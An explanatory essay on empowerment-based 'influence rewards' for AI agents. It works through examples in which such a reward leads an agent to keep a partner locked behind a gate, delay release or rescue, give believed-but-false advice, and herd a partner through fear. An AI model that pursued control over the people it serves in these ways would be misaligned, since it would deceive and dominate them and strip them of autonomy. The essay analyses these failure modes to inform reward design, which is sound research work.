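# When a reward for influencing another agent favours confining it or making it dependent

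## The reward and what it measures

An influence reward scores an artificial agent on how much its actions could determine what later happens to another agent, called the partner. The partner may be a human player in a game, a person working beside a robot, or another program. Researchers have built the reward into game characters and discussed it for robots, usually as one term among several. It is attractive because it can be computed from a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, without a list of tasks or knowledge of the partner's goals. Like curiosity, it is an intrinsic motivation, a reward that arises from an agent's relation to its surroundings and doesn't depend on an assigned task.

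A reward for influencing another agent can favour confining that agent over helping it. In a simple example, a partner tries to move forward through a locked gate at every step, and the agent holds the only key. While the agent keeps the key, it decides which side of the gate the partner ends up on. Once it hands the key over, the partner gets through whatever the agent does. Most people would call handing over the key the helpful act, but an agent rewarded for influence scores higher by keeping it. The figures for this example follow from the definitions below rather than from a published source, and readers can check them by hand.

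### From mutual information to empowerment

The yardstick comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A sender picks a signal X and a receiver gets a signal Y, which noise may have altered. The probabilities p(y|x), the chance of receiving y when the sender picked x, describe the channel completely. Entropy, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about Y before anyone has seen it: 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a fair coin. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

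I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In words, it is the average number of bits that the received signal carries about the sent one. It depends on the channel and also on how often the sender uses each signal. A sender who always transmits the same thing conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best the sender could do:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y), with p(y|x) held fixed

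Without noise, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the sender can bring about. Two outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2, and eight give 3.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this to an agent acting in a world. The agent's actions are the sent signal, and the agent's own sensors, some steps later, are the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

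empowerment(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sᴬ | r)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, Sᴬ is what the agent's sensors register n steps after the first of them, and r is the present state of the world. The value is zero when every action leads to the same sensor reading, or when every action leads to an equally random one. The measure was intended as a single quantity underlying a bacterium's sugar supply, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance. The board game Othello was also given as an example, because players improved once they began to count the moves a position left them.

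They distinguished mutual information from capacity, which matters when estimating influence from recorded behaviour. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same whichever variable is called the cause. Capacity assumes that the sender can choose X freely, so it applies in one direction only. Suppose a robot follows a person around a building. In the logs, the robot's moves will have high mutual information with the person's later positions, even though the person would have walked the same route alone. To estimate capacity, the designer needs a model of what would have happened if the robot had moved differently.

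Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, splits empowerment into two parts, which correspond to the terms of its formula. H(Sᴬ) is the variety of outcomes, and a low H(Sᴬ|A) means that the agent controls which of them occurs. A high score requires both varied outcomes and control over them. It also requires sensors that register the outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of control and of the ability to sense that control.

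### The influence reward

To get the influence reward, keep the agent's actions as the sent signal and replace the agent's sensors with the partner's later state, Sᴾ:

influence reward(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sᴾ | r)

Researchers call this agent-to-partner transfer empowerment. The horizon is the number of steps n between the agent's first action and the measured state, and the designer has to choose it. With a horizon of three steps, a gate that the partner could not reach for another ten steps contributes nothing to transfer empowerment.

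One step is enough to calculate the reward for the gate. The agent opens or shuts it, the partner pushes forward either way, and the partner ends up on the far side if the gate is open and the near side if it is shut. If the agent chooses each action half the time, H(Sᴾ) is 1 bit. The action determines the outcome, so H(Sᴾ|A) is 0 and the influence reward is 1 bit. After the agent has given the key away, its actions don't affect where the partner goes, so the reward is 0.

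Now suppose the partner decides for itself, pushing forward half the time and staying put the other half, and the agent cannot predict which. Shutting the gate still guarantees the near side, but opening it now produces the far side only half the time. As a sender, the agent would do best to open the gate in 40% of cases. Subtracting the 0.40 bits of remaining uncertainty from the 0.72 bits of variety then leaves a reward of 0.32 bits. The partner's discretion therefore reduces the agent's reward by about two thirds. The formula does not distinguish a person exercising a choice from a motor that sometimes fails, because it counts whatever the agent cannot predict as noise.

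The score depends on a model of the partner's behaviour, which somebody has to supply. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) used the score for hostile characters in a dungeon game and assumed that the player picks every available action with equal probability. A better model of the player could give quite different scores for the same state.

A second choice is which part of the other agent's state to measure influence on. Guckelsberger and his co-authors define transfer empowerment on the other character's *sensor* state, and in their game a character's sensors register the relative position of anyone within three cells. An agent that steps left or right in view of the player therefore has influence by this definition, because it changes what the player perceives, even if the step doesn't change what the player can do. Measuring the partner's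 own condition, such as its position or stock of supplies, excludes this kind of influence. For the gate, the choice makes no difference as long as the partner can tell which side it is on.

### Holding the power without using it

All these quantities measure what the agent could bring about. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) give the example of an agent near a cliff. If it maximises its empowerment, it may prefer a spot from which it could jump off, because being able to jump adds to its possible outcomes. It will not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. If the ground is slippery, it keeps some distance from the edge because it could fall by accident.

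The gate works the same way. An agent that holds the key and leaves the gate open forever still scores the full bit at every step, because it *could* shut the gate. Shutting the gate therefore adds nothing to its reward, and a designer who watches the agent for a week may see nothing objectionable. But the agent would lose the full bit if it handed over the key, even if it was never going to shut the gate.

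The agent usually chooses its actions greedily, as Salge and Polani describe for empowerment. For each action available now, it predicts the states that might follow, computes the capacity from each, and averages the results weighted by probability. It then takes the action with the highest average. It could instead evaluate every state of the world and plan a route to the best one, but this generally takes far too much computation. Where the two parties take turns, as in the dungeon game, the agent also has to average over the partner's possible replies before it evaluates its influence.

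The agent uses the distribution that achieves the capacity only to value a state, not to choose an action. With the coin-flipping partner, it calculates that opening 40% of the time would convey the most information, and it uses that rate to value the state. Under the greedy rule, the agent compares two actions at the gate. With the partner that always pushes forward, keeping the key leads to a state worth 1 bit and handing it over leads to a state worth 0, so the agent keeps the key.

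### Three directions

With two parties, a designer could reward several channels, and the argument about help and control depends mostly on the differences between them. Game designers have combined three. The first runs from the agent's actions to the agent's own sensors. This is ordinary empowerment, which tends to keep the agent in working order. The second runs from the partner's actions to the partner's sensors, and an agent that raises it increases what the partner can do for itself. The third runs from the agent's actions to the partner's state, and this is the influence reward.

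The gate example shows the difference between the partner's empowerment and the agent's influence. In the table, the influence reward is calculated for a partner that always pushes forward, while the partner's empowerment is calculated for a partner that can either push or stay put.

| Situation | Influence reward | Partner's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the key and always opens | 1 bit | 1 bit |
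| Agent holds the key and opens at random, half the time | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| Agent holds the key and never opens | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Partner holds the key | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An agent gets the same influence reward whether it acts as a considerate gatekeeper, an erratic one or a jailer. The reward drops only when its partner no longer needs a gatekeeper.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton added the influence reward to keep a computer-controlled companion near the player. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), they wanted the companion to help the player through a dungeon without a script. They also rewarded it for its own empowerment and for the player's, but neither of these rewards keeps it close. Far from the player, nothing the companion does within its horizon affects the player's options, so the player's empowerment has the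 same value wherever the companion stands, and the companion gains nothing by approaching. The companion's own empowerment may even lead it away from a player in a narrow corridor, where it would have few places to go. Adding the influence reward increased the reward for positions near the player, and the companion followed the player through the corridor.

The designers wanted what they called operational proximity, which means being in a position to affect the partner, though not necessarily next to it. A companion that can work terminals but cannot fight might be most useful at the far end of the building, where it could unlock doors. Operational proximity is a sensible goal for an assistant, because an assistant that cannot affect its partner cannot help it.

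However, this measure does not distinguish being well placed to help from being well placed to harm. The 2018 dungeon game shows this clearly. Both it and the companion game use a coupled reward, a weighted sum of the three quantities. The weight on the player's empowerment was +0.5 for the companion, and Guckelsberger and colleagues set it to −0.5 by default for the hostile character. The weight on influence was positive in both games, 0.3 for the companion and 0.1 for the adversary. In both, the designers needed the influence term to keep the character within reach of the player, and the sign of the weight on the player's empowerment determined whether the character helped or hindered. Salge and Polani generally prefer to use the channel in the other direction, from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, partly because rewarding the robot's influence could encourage it to take control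 away from the human.

### Rewarding influence that actually happens

A better-known reward has a similar name and measures something else. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent for the effect that the action it has just taken has on what another agent does. The agent imagines other actions it might have taken and works out how the partner would have responded to each. Averaging those responses, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each action, gives the partner's behaviour as it would look to someone who ignored the agent. The reward is the gap between that average and the partner's behaviour given the real action:

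realised influence = D[ p(partner's action | agent's action, s) ‖ p(partner's action | s) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and s is the situation the partner faces. With several partners, the agent receives the sum of their divergences. Averaged over many steps, each divergence comes to the mutual information between the agent's actions and that partner's, under the policy the agent actually follows, with no maximum taken over p(a).

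Suppose the partner looks at the gate first, then walks if it is open and waits if it is shut. If the agent opens the gate one time in ten, it earns 3.32 bits of realised influence for each opening and 0.15 for each refusal, an average of 0.47. If it always opens the gate, it earns nothing, because the partner's behaviour never departs from its average. The influence reward is 1 bit in both cases. An agent rewarded for realised influence therefore has to keep varying what it does, whereas an agent on the influence reward can do nothing as long as it keeps control of the gate.

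The two rewards also differ in what they count as an effect. Jaques and colleagues measure effects on the partner's actions, and they acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence those actions in a non-cooperative way. The influence reward measures effects on where the partner ends up. The partner that pushes forward whether or not the gate is open takes the same next action either way, so the agent earns no realised influence from the gate. The agent still earns the full bit of influence reward, because shutting the gate changes where the partner ends up.

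## Computing the agent's influence over a free partner

The partner at the gate only ever pushed forward. Most partners that an agent might assist can go to several places and decide for themselves which one. The influence reward then depends on how closely their decisions follow what the agent does. Writing the reward as a difference between two entropies makes this visible:

influence reward(r) = max over p(a) of [ H(Sᴾ | r) − H(Sᴾ | A, r) ]

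The first entropy measures how much the partner's final state varies, and the second measures how much of that variation remains once the agent's action is known. The agent can increase the difference between them by gaining more outcomes to choose from or by reducing the variation it does not control. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani describe the corresponding failures in an agent's control over its own state as a lack of reachability and a lack of controllability.

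A partner that makes up its mind without regard to the agent adds to the second entropy, as the coin-flipping partner at the gate does. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, make the same point about empowerment in general, that it leaves out the variation a noisy system would show whatever the agent did. A partner that listens to the agent and then decides to follow also chooses freely, but its choice adds nothing to the second entropy because it is predictable from the agent's action.

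More outcomes raise the reward whether or not anybody cares about them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show this for a human's empowerment. They compare two robots, each of which leaves the human three moves. With the first robot, the human can operate a board of seven switches but can't reach any of their four possible goals. With the second, the switches do nothing, but the human can reach any of the four goals. The human's empowerment is 9 bits with the first robot and about 3.7 bits with the second. The influence reward has the same weakness. An agent that can direct a compliant partner to any of four rooms earns 2 bits. If the designer also records which of eight seats the partner takes, and the agent can direct that too, it earns 5 bits.

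### A partner with four destinations

Suppose the agent indicates one of four destinations. The partner goes there with probability q, the reliability. Otherwise, the partner picks one of the four uniformly at random, so it may still go to the indicated one. This example and its variants below are not from a published source, and their figures are calculated from the formula.

The partner reaches the indicated destination with probability q + (1 − q)/4, which is (1 + 3q)/4. It reaches each of the other three with probability (1 − q)/4. These probabilities are the same whichever destination the agent indicates, so H(Sᴾ|A) does not depend on how often the agent uses each signal. The agent therefore only has to make H(Sᴾ) as large as possible. With four destinations the maximum is 2 bits, and the agent reaches it by indicating each destination a quarter of the time. The capacity is

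C(q) = 2 + ((1 + 3q)/4) · log₂((1 + 3q)/4) + 3 · ((1 − q)/4) · log₂((1 − q)/4)

where a term with probability zero counts as zero. At q = 0.5 the partner reaches the indicated destination with probability 0.625 and each of the others with probability 0.125. The entropy of those four numbers is 1.55 bits, which leaves 0.45.

| Reliability q | Chance of reaching the indicated destination | H(Sᴾ given A) | Influence reward |
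|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 1.55 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 0.75 | 81.25% | 0.99 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 0.50 bits | 1.50 bits |
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The reward rises slowly at first, then steeply, as the partner becomes more likely to follow the agent. A partner that follows half the time gives the agent less than a quarter of the reward it gets from one that always follows. Raising the probability of following from 0.9 to 1 adds slightly more reward than raising it from 0 to 0.5. The increase from 0.99 to 1 alone adds 0.076 bits, more than three times as much as the increase from 0 to 0.1. For a given increase in probability, the agent therefore gains most by removing the remaining independence of a partner that already follows almost always.

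The reward depends on both the number of destinations and the partner's reliability, q. With four destinations and q = 0.5, the reward is 0.45 bits. Doubling the destinations to eight raises it to 0.78 bits, while keeping four destinations and raising q to 0.75 raises it to 1.01 bits. A partner with only two destinations that always follows gives almost the same reward, 1 bit.

The best mix of signals is obvious here from the symmetry, but in most environments it has to be computed. For a finite list of actions and states, the exact method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Guckelsberger and colleagues give for both empowerment and the influence reward. The algorithm starts with any mix that uses every action and works out how often each outcome would occur. For each action, it then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of that action's outcomes and the average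 distribution under the mix. It gives more weight to actions with large divergences, because their outcomes are more distinctive, and repeats. At every round, the weighted average of the divergences is a lower bound on the capacity and the largest divergence is an upper bound, so the designer can stop when the two are close enough. The amount of computation depends mostly on the horizon. Four actions over five steps already give 1,024 action sequences to compare. The algorithm also doesn't directly handle continuous positions and speeds, for which Salge and Polani list several approximations.

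### When good advice earns the reward

The example doesn't include a reason for the partner to follow the agent. The simplest reason is that following helps the partner. Suppose one of four parking bays is free each morning, and the agent can see which one but the partner can't. A partner that picks at random finds the free bay a quarter of the time. If the agent tells the truth, the second column of the table shows how often a partner that follows with reliability q finds it. A partner that notices this will follow more, which raises the agent's reward from 0 towards 2 bits and wastes less of the partner's time, so an agent can earn the reward by being useful.

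The advice doesn't have to be true, though. The capacity is calculated over all four signals the agent could send, three of which would be false on any given morning. As long as the partner believes the agent, the state is worth 2 bits whichever bay the agent names. It would also be worth 2 bits if the partner always went to the next bay along from the one named, because the agent could still determine where the partner ended up.

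Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for the information that events carry about a person's goal. In their smallest case, a person has two possible goals and achieves the intended one 90% of the time, which yields 0.9 bits of information. They then swap the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal has the effects that pursuing the other used to have. The information is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

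The agent gets less reward when its partner can check the advice. Suppose that, when the agent names an occupied bay, the partner notices half the time and finds the free one by itself. The agent would then convey the most information by naming the free bay one time in seven and each of the others two times in seven. The reward is 1.664 − 0.857 = 0.807 bits, down from 2. If the partner always notices, it parks in the free bay every morning whatever the agent does, and the reward is 0. So the agent is rewarded for good advice only to the extent that the partner couldn't have told it from bad advice.

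### Two pathways to the partner's state

The agent can affect where the partner ends up by changing the world around it or by changing what it decides to do. Salge and Polani distinguish these as two causal pathways. In the first, an action alters the environment and the other party perceives the result. In the second, the other party also responds to what it perceives, and its response alters the environment further. They illustrate the second pathway with a robot that copies a person's movements whenever it can see them. The person has a high influence on the robot's position wherever the robot can see them, without having to touch it.

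For the influence reward, both pathways appear in the table of probabilities that goes into the capacity:

p(sᴾ | a, r) = Σ over b of π(b | a, r) · P(sᴾ | a, b, r)

Here b is the partner's action, π is the partner's policy, the probability that it does b after the agent does a, and P describes how the world responds to both actions. The agent's action a appears in both π and P. At the locked gate it matters only in P, because the partner pushes regardless and the gate determines the result. With the four destinations it matters only in π, because the partner could walk anywhere and the agent's signal changes where it wants to go. Once the designer has summed over b, the capacity no longer shows whether the influence came through π or P. To find out, the designer has to keep the two separate and recompute the reward with one of them held fixed.

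van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, isolated the pathway through the partner's decision. They measured the capacity from one agent's action to the other's *next action* instead of its next state, so a shove or a locked door counts for nothing unless the partner reacts to it. They added this quantity to the reward of two simulated agents that were learning a task together. A speaker knew which of several landmarks was the target and sent a symbol, and a listener had to go there. In the hardest version, the listener could not see the landmarks and had to steer around six obstacles. The addition cut the listener's average distance from the target from 0.520 to 0.440 and more than halved its collisions, compared with the same learning method without it. In the easiest version, where a fixed symbol for each landmark was enough, it made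 the distance worse, from 0.221 to 0.414.

When the researchers then held each symbol constant for several steps, the listener moved in a consistent direction or waited. They describe this as nearly perfect control by the speaker over the listener's actions. The control served both agents because they shared one task reward, so the speaker had nothing to gain from misdirection. The training shaped the listener as well as the speaker.

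Salge and Polani object that a robot rewarded for its influence on a person cannot optimise the person's reactions, and that people should not have to optimise them for the robot's sake. A robot cannot rewrite a person's policy, but it can change the circumstances in which the person decides. A person with few alternatives may follow the robot's advice as reliably as one who has learnt that the advice is good.

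### Whether control is a limited resource

Salge and Polani have a more basic worry about rewarding a robot's influence. They argue that control over any one shared variable is limited, so if one party has full control of it, the other has none. Their example is a robot that shuts down whenever a person comes too close. The person's influence over the robot's position is greatest in a ring around the shutdown distance, where the robot's influence over its own position begins to fall.

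Physical coupling gives similar results. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two motorised pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon, each controlled to maximise its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. With motors of similar strength, both could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. When the right pendulum instead acted to maximise the *left* one's empowerment, the left one got upright with motors too weak to manage it alone. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the agents have a fixed amount of control to share. Their method treats each agent's effect on the other as interference, and they leave measuring influence over others to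 future work.

A formal version of the limit comes from Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*. They treat two agents acting at the same moment as two senders on one channel. If Rᴬ and Rᴮ are the amounts of information that the senders A and B get into the environment's next state R, then

Rᴬ + Rᴮ ≤ I(A,B; R)

and the right-hand side can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe the state. In general only one of the two can send at its maximum rate. A light on a staircase with a switch at each end is a simple case. Either person can set the light if they know the position of the other switch, but the light is only on or off, so there is 1 bit to share. With two lamps and a switch for each, both people have a full bit and neither loses anything. Capdepuy and colleagues note that such exceptions exist. They also found that coordinating the two agents'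 actions can increase the total, at most doubling it in the channels they sampled.

The argument therefore holds for full control of a single variable by two parties who act at once. Advice doesn't fit that description, because the partner acts after the agent and knows what the agent has indicated. Compare an agent that drives its partner to one of the four destinations with an agent that names a destination and lets the partner walk:

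| Arrangement | Influence reward | Partner's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drives, and the partner cannot steer or get out | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Partner walks and always follows the advice | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Partner walks and ignores the advice | 0 bits | 2 bits |

In the middle row the two scores add up to 4 bits, although the partner's destination can carry only 2. This is possible because the influence reward measures how much the agent could determine given the partner's habit of following, while the partner's empowerment measures how much the partner could determine if it set that habit aside and chose freely. Both cannot happen on the same trip. The partner can start going its own way without anyone's permission, and the agent's influence then disappears. Guidance that the partner chooses to follow need not reduce the partner's control, and a designer can see this only by computing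 the partner's empowerment as well.

### Unpredictable partners and poor models

The reward is computed from the designer's model of the partner, so a vague model lowers it just as an erratic partner does.

The effect of real unpredictability is clearest in a simulation by Salge and colleagues of two discs that move on a flat surface and can collide. They computed the first disc's empowerment over four steps from many starting positions, simulating each of 625 sequences of turns ten times. The second disc turned at random, moved in a straight line that the first disc's model took into account, or stayed fixed. Collisions with the randomly turning disc left the first disc with substantially less empowerment than collisions with a predictable or fixed one.

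Salge and Polani argue that model error from too little training has an effect equivalent to randomness in the partner's behaviour. The capacity depends only on the probabilities p(sᴾ|a), so if a row of that table spreads the probability over several destinations, H(Sᴾ|A) rises by the same amount whether the partner chose at random or the designer didn't know where it would go.

The reward depends on how the partner is modelled, even when the partner and its surroundings stay the same. If a partner follows the agent half the time and otherwise always goes to the café, one of four destinations, a model that includes the café habit gives a reward of 0.81 bits. A model that includes only how often the partner follows, and treats the rest as random, gives 0.45 bits. The lower value would be correct for a partner that chose at random whenever it didn't follow. Salge and Polani demonstrate the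 effect on a robot's own empowerment near a person by changing only the model of how the person would move. The more accurate model increased the difference between good and bad positions for the robot, because less of the person's movement counted as noise.

Some modelling mistakes can raise the reward. Ignorance spreads the probabilities out, but a confident error can concentrate them in the wrong place. If the designer assumes that the partner always follows, the calculation gives 2 bits for a partner whose true value is 0.45. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise say that their bounds apply to a real human only as far as the model of that human is accurate. Van der Heiden and colleagues use a more cautious estimate. They train a network to guess the speaker's action from the listener's response, and the better it guesses, the higher the estimate. A poor network can only underestimate the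 influence, provided that the examples reflect what the partner would really do. Their examples came partly from a learned model of the environment, so an error in that model could still raise the estimate.

The agent can raise its reward either by learning about the partner or by making the partner more predictable. Discovering the café habit raises the reward from 0.45 to 0.81 bits without changing the partner's life. If the partner really does choose at random, raising its reliability from 0.5 to about 0.67 yields the same increase. A designer who sees the reward rise during training can recompute it for earlier states with the latest model. If the recomputed rewards match the later ones, the agent has mostly learnt about the partner. If they stay low, the partner's situation has changed, and the designer should find out what the agent did to change it.

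## Confinement and herding

The simplest way for an agent to make its partner more predictable is to limit where the partner can go. For example, part of a yard with eight cells might be a pen whose gate only the agent can work. If the agent shuts the gate, the partner ends up somewhere in the pen. If the agent leaves it open, the partner is equally likely to end up in any of the eight cells, including those in the pen. This example and its variants below are not taken from a published source, and their figures follow from the definition of the influence reward.

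### What a tighter pen is worth

The agent's choice to shut or open the gate affects only whether the partner ends up inside the pen. The cells within the pen are equally likely either way, so knowing the exact cell adds no information about the agent's choice. The partner always ends up inside if the agent shuts the gate, and does so with probability p, the pen's share of the yard, if the agent opens it. Information theorists call a channel with these two inputs and two outcomes a Z-channel, because a diagram linking each input to its possible outcomes looks like the letter.

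Let x be the proportion of times the sender opens the gate, and h(p) the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Then

I = h(x(1 − p)) − x · h(p)

Here x(1 − p) is the chance that the partner ends up outside. The second term arises only when the gate is open, because a shut gate leaves no doubt. Choosing the x that makes I largest gives the capacity:

C = log₂(1 + 2^(−h(p)/(1 − p)))

For a four-cell pen, p is 1/2 and h(p) is 1 bit, so the capacity is log₂(1.25), or 0.32 bits. This is the same channel as the gate with the coin-flipping partner. For a one-cell pen, p is 1/8 and h(p) is 0.544 bits, so the capacity is log₂(1.65), or 0.72 bits.

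| Cells in the pen | Chance that a free partner is there anyway | Influence reward | Partner's empowerment while shut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 6 | 75% | 0.14 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 0.32 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 25% | 0.56 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |

The tighter pen gives a higher reward, and the partner loses more when that pen is shut. The last column assumes that the partner can reach, within the horizon, any cell open to it.

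The size of the pen affects the reward only through p, the chance that the partner would be there without being confined. The agent earns most by confining the partner somewhere it would otherwise never go. Suppose the agent can lock a person in a room. If the room is the kitchen, where the person spends half the day anyway, the reward is 0.32 bits. If it is a cupboard the person would never enter, the reward is 1 bit, the most a single gate can give.

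More pens raise the reward further. If the agent can choose between two one-cell pens, one at each end of the yard, it earns 1.25 bits. If it can confine the partner to any of the eight cells, it earns the full 3 bits. In that last case, the capacity calculation assigns no weight to leaving the partner free, because an observer can't learn anything about the agent's choice from a free partner's position.

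If the partner gets the key, the agent's influence falls to 0 whatever the size of the pen.

### Immobility for good earns nothing

The influence reward favours confining a partner while keeping a way to control where it goes, rather than immobilising it completely. If the agent welds the gate shut with the partner inside, the partner is in the same cell whatever the agent does next, so the reward is 0 bits.

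The reward is zero only when the agent can't change where its partner ends up. If the partner can't walk but the agent can carry it to any of the eight cells, the reward is still 3 bits. A designer therefore shouldn't count on the zero reward to keep the agent from injuring or disabling its partner. It discourages this only when the agent would also lose its own means of moving the partner.

An agent rewarded for its *own* empowerment has no such reason to keep another agent responsive. If other agents' actions count only as interference, as in the pendulum simulation by Shah and colleagues, immobilising a partner out of the way can increase the agent's reward. When a reward combines the agent's own empowerment with its influence over the partner, the two terms can favour different treatment of the partner, and the result depends on their weights.

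The agent's reward also depends on how readily the partner would leave. Salge and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued that people suffer mentally when their actions seem to have random effects or none. Suppose that a partner in the one-cell pen has half given up, so that when the gate opens it stays where it is half the time and otherwise wanders at random as before. The agent's reward drops from 0.72 to 0.27 bits. The reward is 0 if the partner never leaves and highest if it would leave at once.

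### Why the agent puts off release

So far the figures value a single state. An agent that plans ahead adds up the rewards of all the states to come, usually with a discount factor, a number below 1 by which each step's reward shrinks relative to the step before. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward of 0.72 bits is worth

0.72 + 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.9² × 0.72 + … = 0.72 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 7.2 discounted bits

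Suppose the agent can open the gate only once and can never recapture the partner. Holding the partner indefinitely is then worth 7.2 discounted bits and releasing it is worth 0, because the option to release has value to the agent only until the agent uses it. The comparison is the same at the next step, so an agent that delays release once will keep delaying it. A greedy agent also holds the partner, because it compares 0.72 bits with 0.

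If a designer offered the agent a bonus for releasing its partner, the bonus would have to exceed 7.2 bits, or 72 bits for a more patient agent with a discount factor of 0.99. With a smaller bonus, the agent would never release the partner. If a timer instead ends the agent's control after ten more steps, holding the partner until then is worth 4.7 discounted bits, and the agent does so for all ten steps.

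Some confinement is supposed to be temporary and good for the partner. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues discuss teachers who restrict their students so that the students master a technique. One of their examples is a drawing program that limits a person to thick brushes. They call such antagonism positive when the constraint is temporary and benefits the other party in the long run, and negative when it is permanent. They also concede that an agent may struggle to work out how long a constraint should last. An influence reward does not help with this. If the person would otherwise use eight brushes equally often, and the program can restrict them to one, the program earns the same 0.72 bits as the agent with the one-cell pen. It earns the same reward after the student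 has mastered the brush, so the reward gives it no reason to lift the restriction.

The same arithmetic applies to rescue. Suppose a fallen tree traps the partner in one cell, and the agent has the only saw. The agent didn't trap the partner, but the state is worth 0.72 bits as long as the partner is stuck and the agent could free it, and 0 once the partner walks away. Judged by the influence reward alone, the agent should stay nearby with the saw and leave the partner trapped.

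Salge and Polani simulated a similar situation. A laser blocked a person's way but did not harm the robot, which could stand in the beam and let the person past. They computed the person's empowerment for each position of the robot and found it highest where the robot blocked the laser. A robot rewarded for the *person's* empowerment would therefore step into the beam whenever the person was near enough to use the gap. A robot rewarded for its influence on the person gains nothing by staying there. It does as well beside the beam, as long as it can step in or out at the next moment, and if it could switch the laser off for good, it would lose reward by doing so.

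### The power to recapture

The result is different if the agent can recapture the partner at will. When the partner is free, the agent can either fetch it back, which is certain to put it in the pen, or leave it alone, which lets it end up in any of the eight cells. These options form the same Z-channel as before, worth the same 0.72 bits. The agent now gets the same reward whether it holds or releases the partner, because the reward is for having the ability to confine it.

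The partner has no choices in the pen and eight at large, as long as the agent leaves it alone. But the influence reward is the same in both cases, so anything else in the agent's reward determines which one it chooses. The agent lets the partner out if guarding the pen takes effort, and keeps it in if chasing takes effort.

Unreliable recapture also breaks the tie. Suppose that an attempt at recapture works half the time and otherwise leaves the partner in a random cell. The state with the partner at large is then worth 0.16 bits, compared with 0.72 for the state with the partner in the pen. The agent therefore has a reason both to hold on to the partner and to get better at catching it. A tracking collar that made recapture certain would raise the value of the at-large state to 0.72 bits. The partner would roam exactly as before, so an observer could not detect this change from its movements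 alone.

A short horizon favours closer confinement here, even though it might look like the cautious setting. If fetching the partner takes five steps, an agent with a three-step horizon assigns a value of 0 to the partner being at large, so it keeps the partner in the pen. An agent with a horizon of five steps or more values the partner equally whether it is penned or at large.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, counts such a power as a loss of freedom even if nobody uses it. According to *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), a person whose doors are all open is still unfree if a doorkeeper could shut one at will, however kind the doorkeeper is. The agent receives an influence reward for having the doorkeeper's power. It also receives the reward for power that Pettit would not call domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes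 his example of such power, in which a woman gives a friend the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on demand.

### Herding without a fence

An agent can also steer a partner without a pen, by using the way the partner reacts. Suppose the partner fears the agent, which approaches from one of four sides. With probability 0.95 the partner runs directly away, and otherwise the partner picks one of the four directions at random. This is the same setup as the example of the four destinations, with flight in place of advice. So overall the partner goes the way the agent drives it with probability 0.9625 and each of the other ways with probability 0.0125. This leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the influence reward is 1.71 bits, more than twice the reward from the tightest single pen.

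The influence reward is also 1.71 bits if the partner trusts the agent instead of fearing it, and goes in the direction the agent points with reliability 0.95. The frightened partner goes south when the agent approaches from the north, while the trusting partner goes north when the agent points north. As with the parking bays, this difference does not change the capacity, so the reward does not distinguish fear from trust.

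The partner's own empowerment doesn't distinguish fear from trust either. In the pen it fell to 0, which would have alerted a designer who computed it. But a partner with a groundless fear of the agent can still walk in any of the four directions, so its empowerment is 2 bits, the same as the trusting partner's. If the agent really would injure a partner that stood still, and the model and the horizon both cover the injury, the partner's empowerment falls, because standing still leads to a state with fewer options.

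Researchers have studied this kind of control for years as shepherding, in which a few outside agents control the movement of many others. *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding* (2025) uses a model in which sheep run from all nearby dogs, and the closest dog has the most effect. *Shepherding Heterogeneous Flocks* (2023) lists possible applications beyond herding animals, including crowd control and cleaning up oil spills.

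Herding manoeuvres can emerge without being programmed. *Emergent Strategies for Shepherding a Flock* (2022) describes a simulated shepherd that could only repel its herd and was optimised to move the herd and keep it together. The strategies that emerged, driving, droving and mustering, resemble what shepherds do in the field. Which one appeared depended on the size of the herd and the speed of the shepherd. This shepherd had a destination to reach and no influence reward, so the result is only indirect evidence about the agents discussed here. It suggests that an optimiser will find a partner's avoidance and use it if that helps its score.

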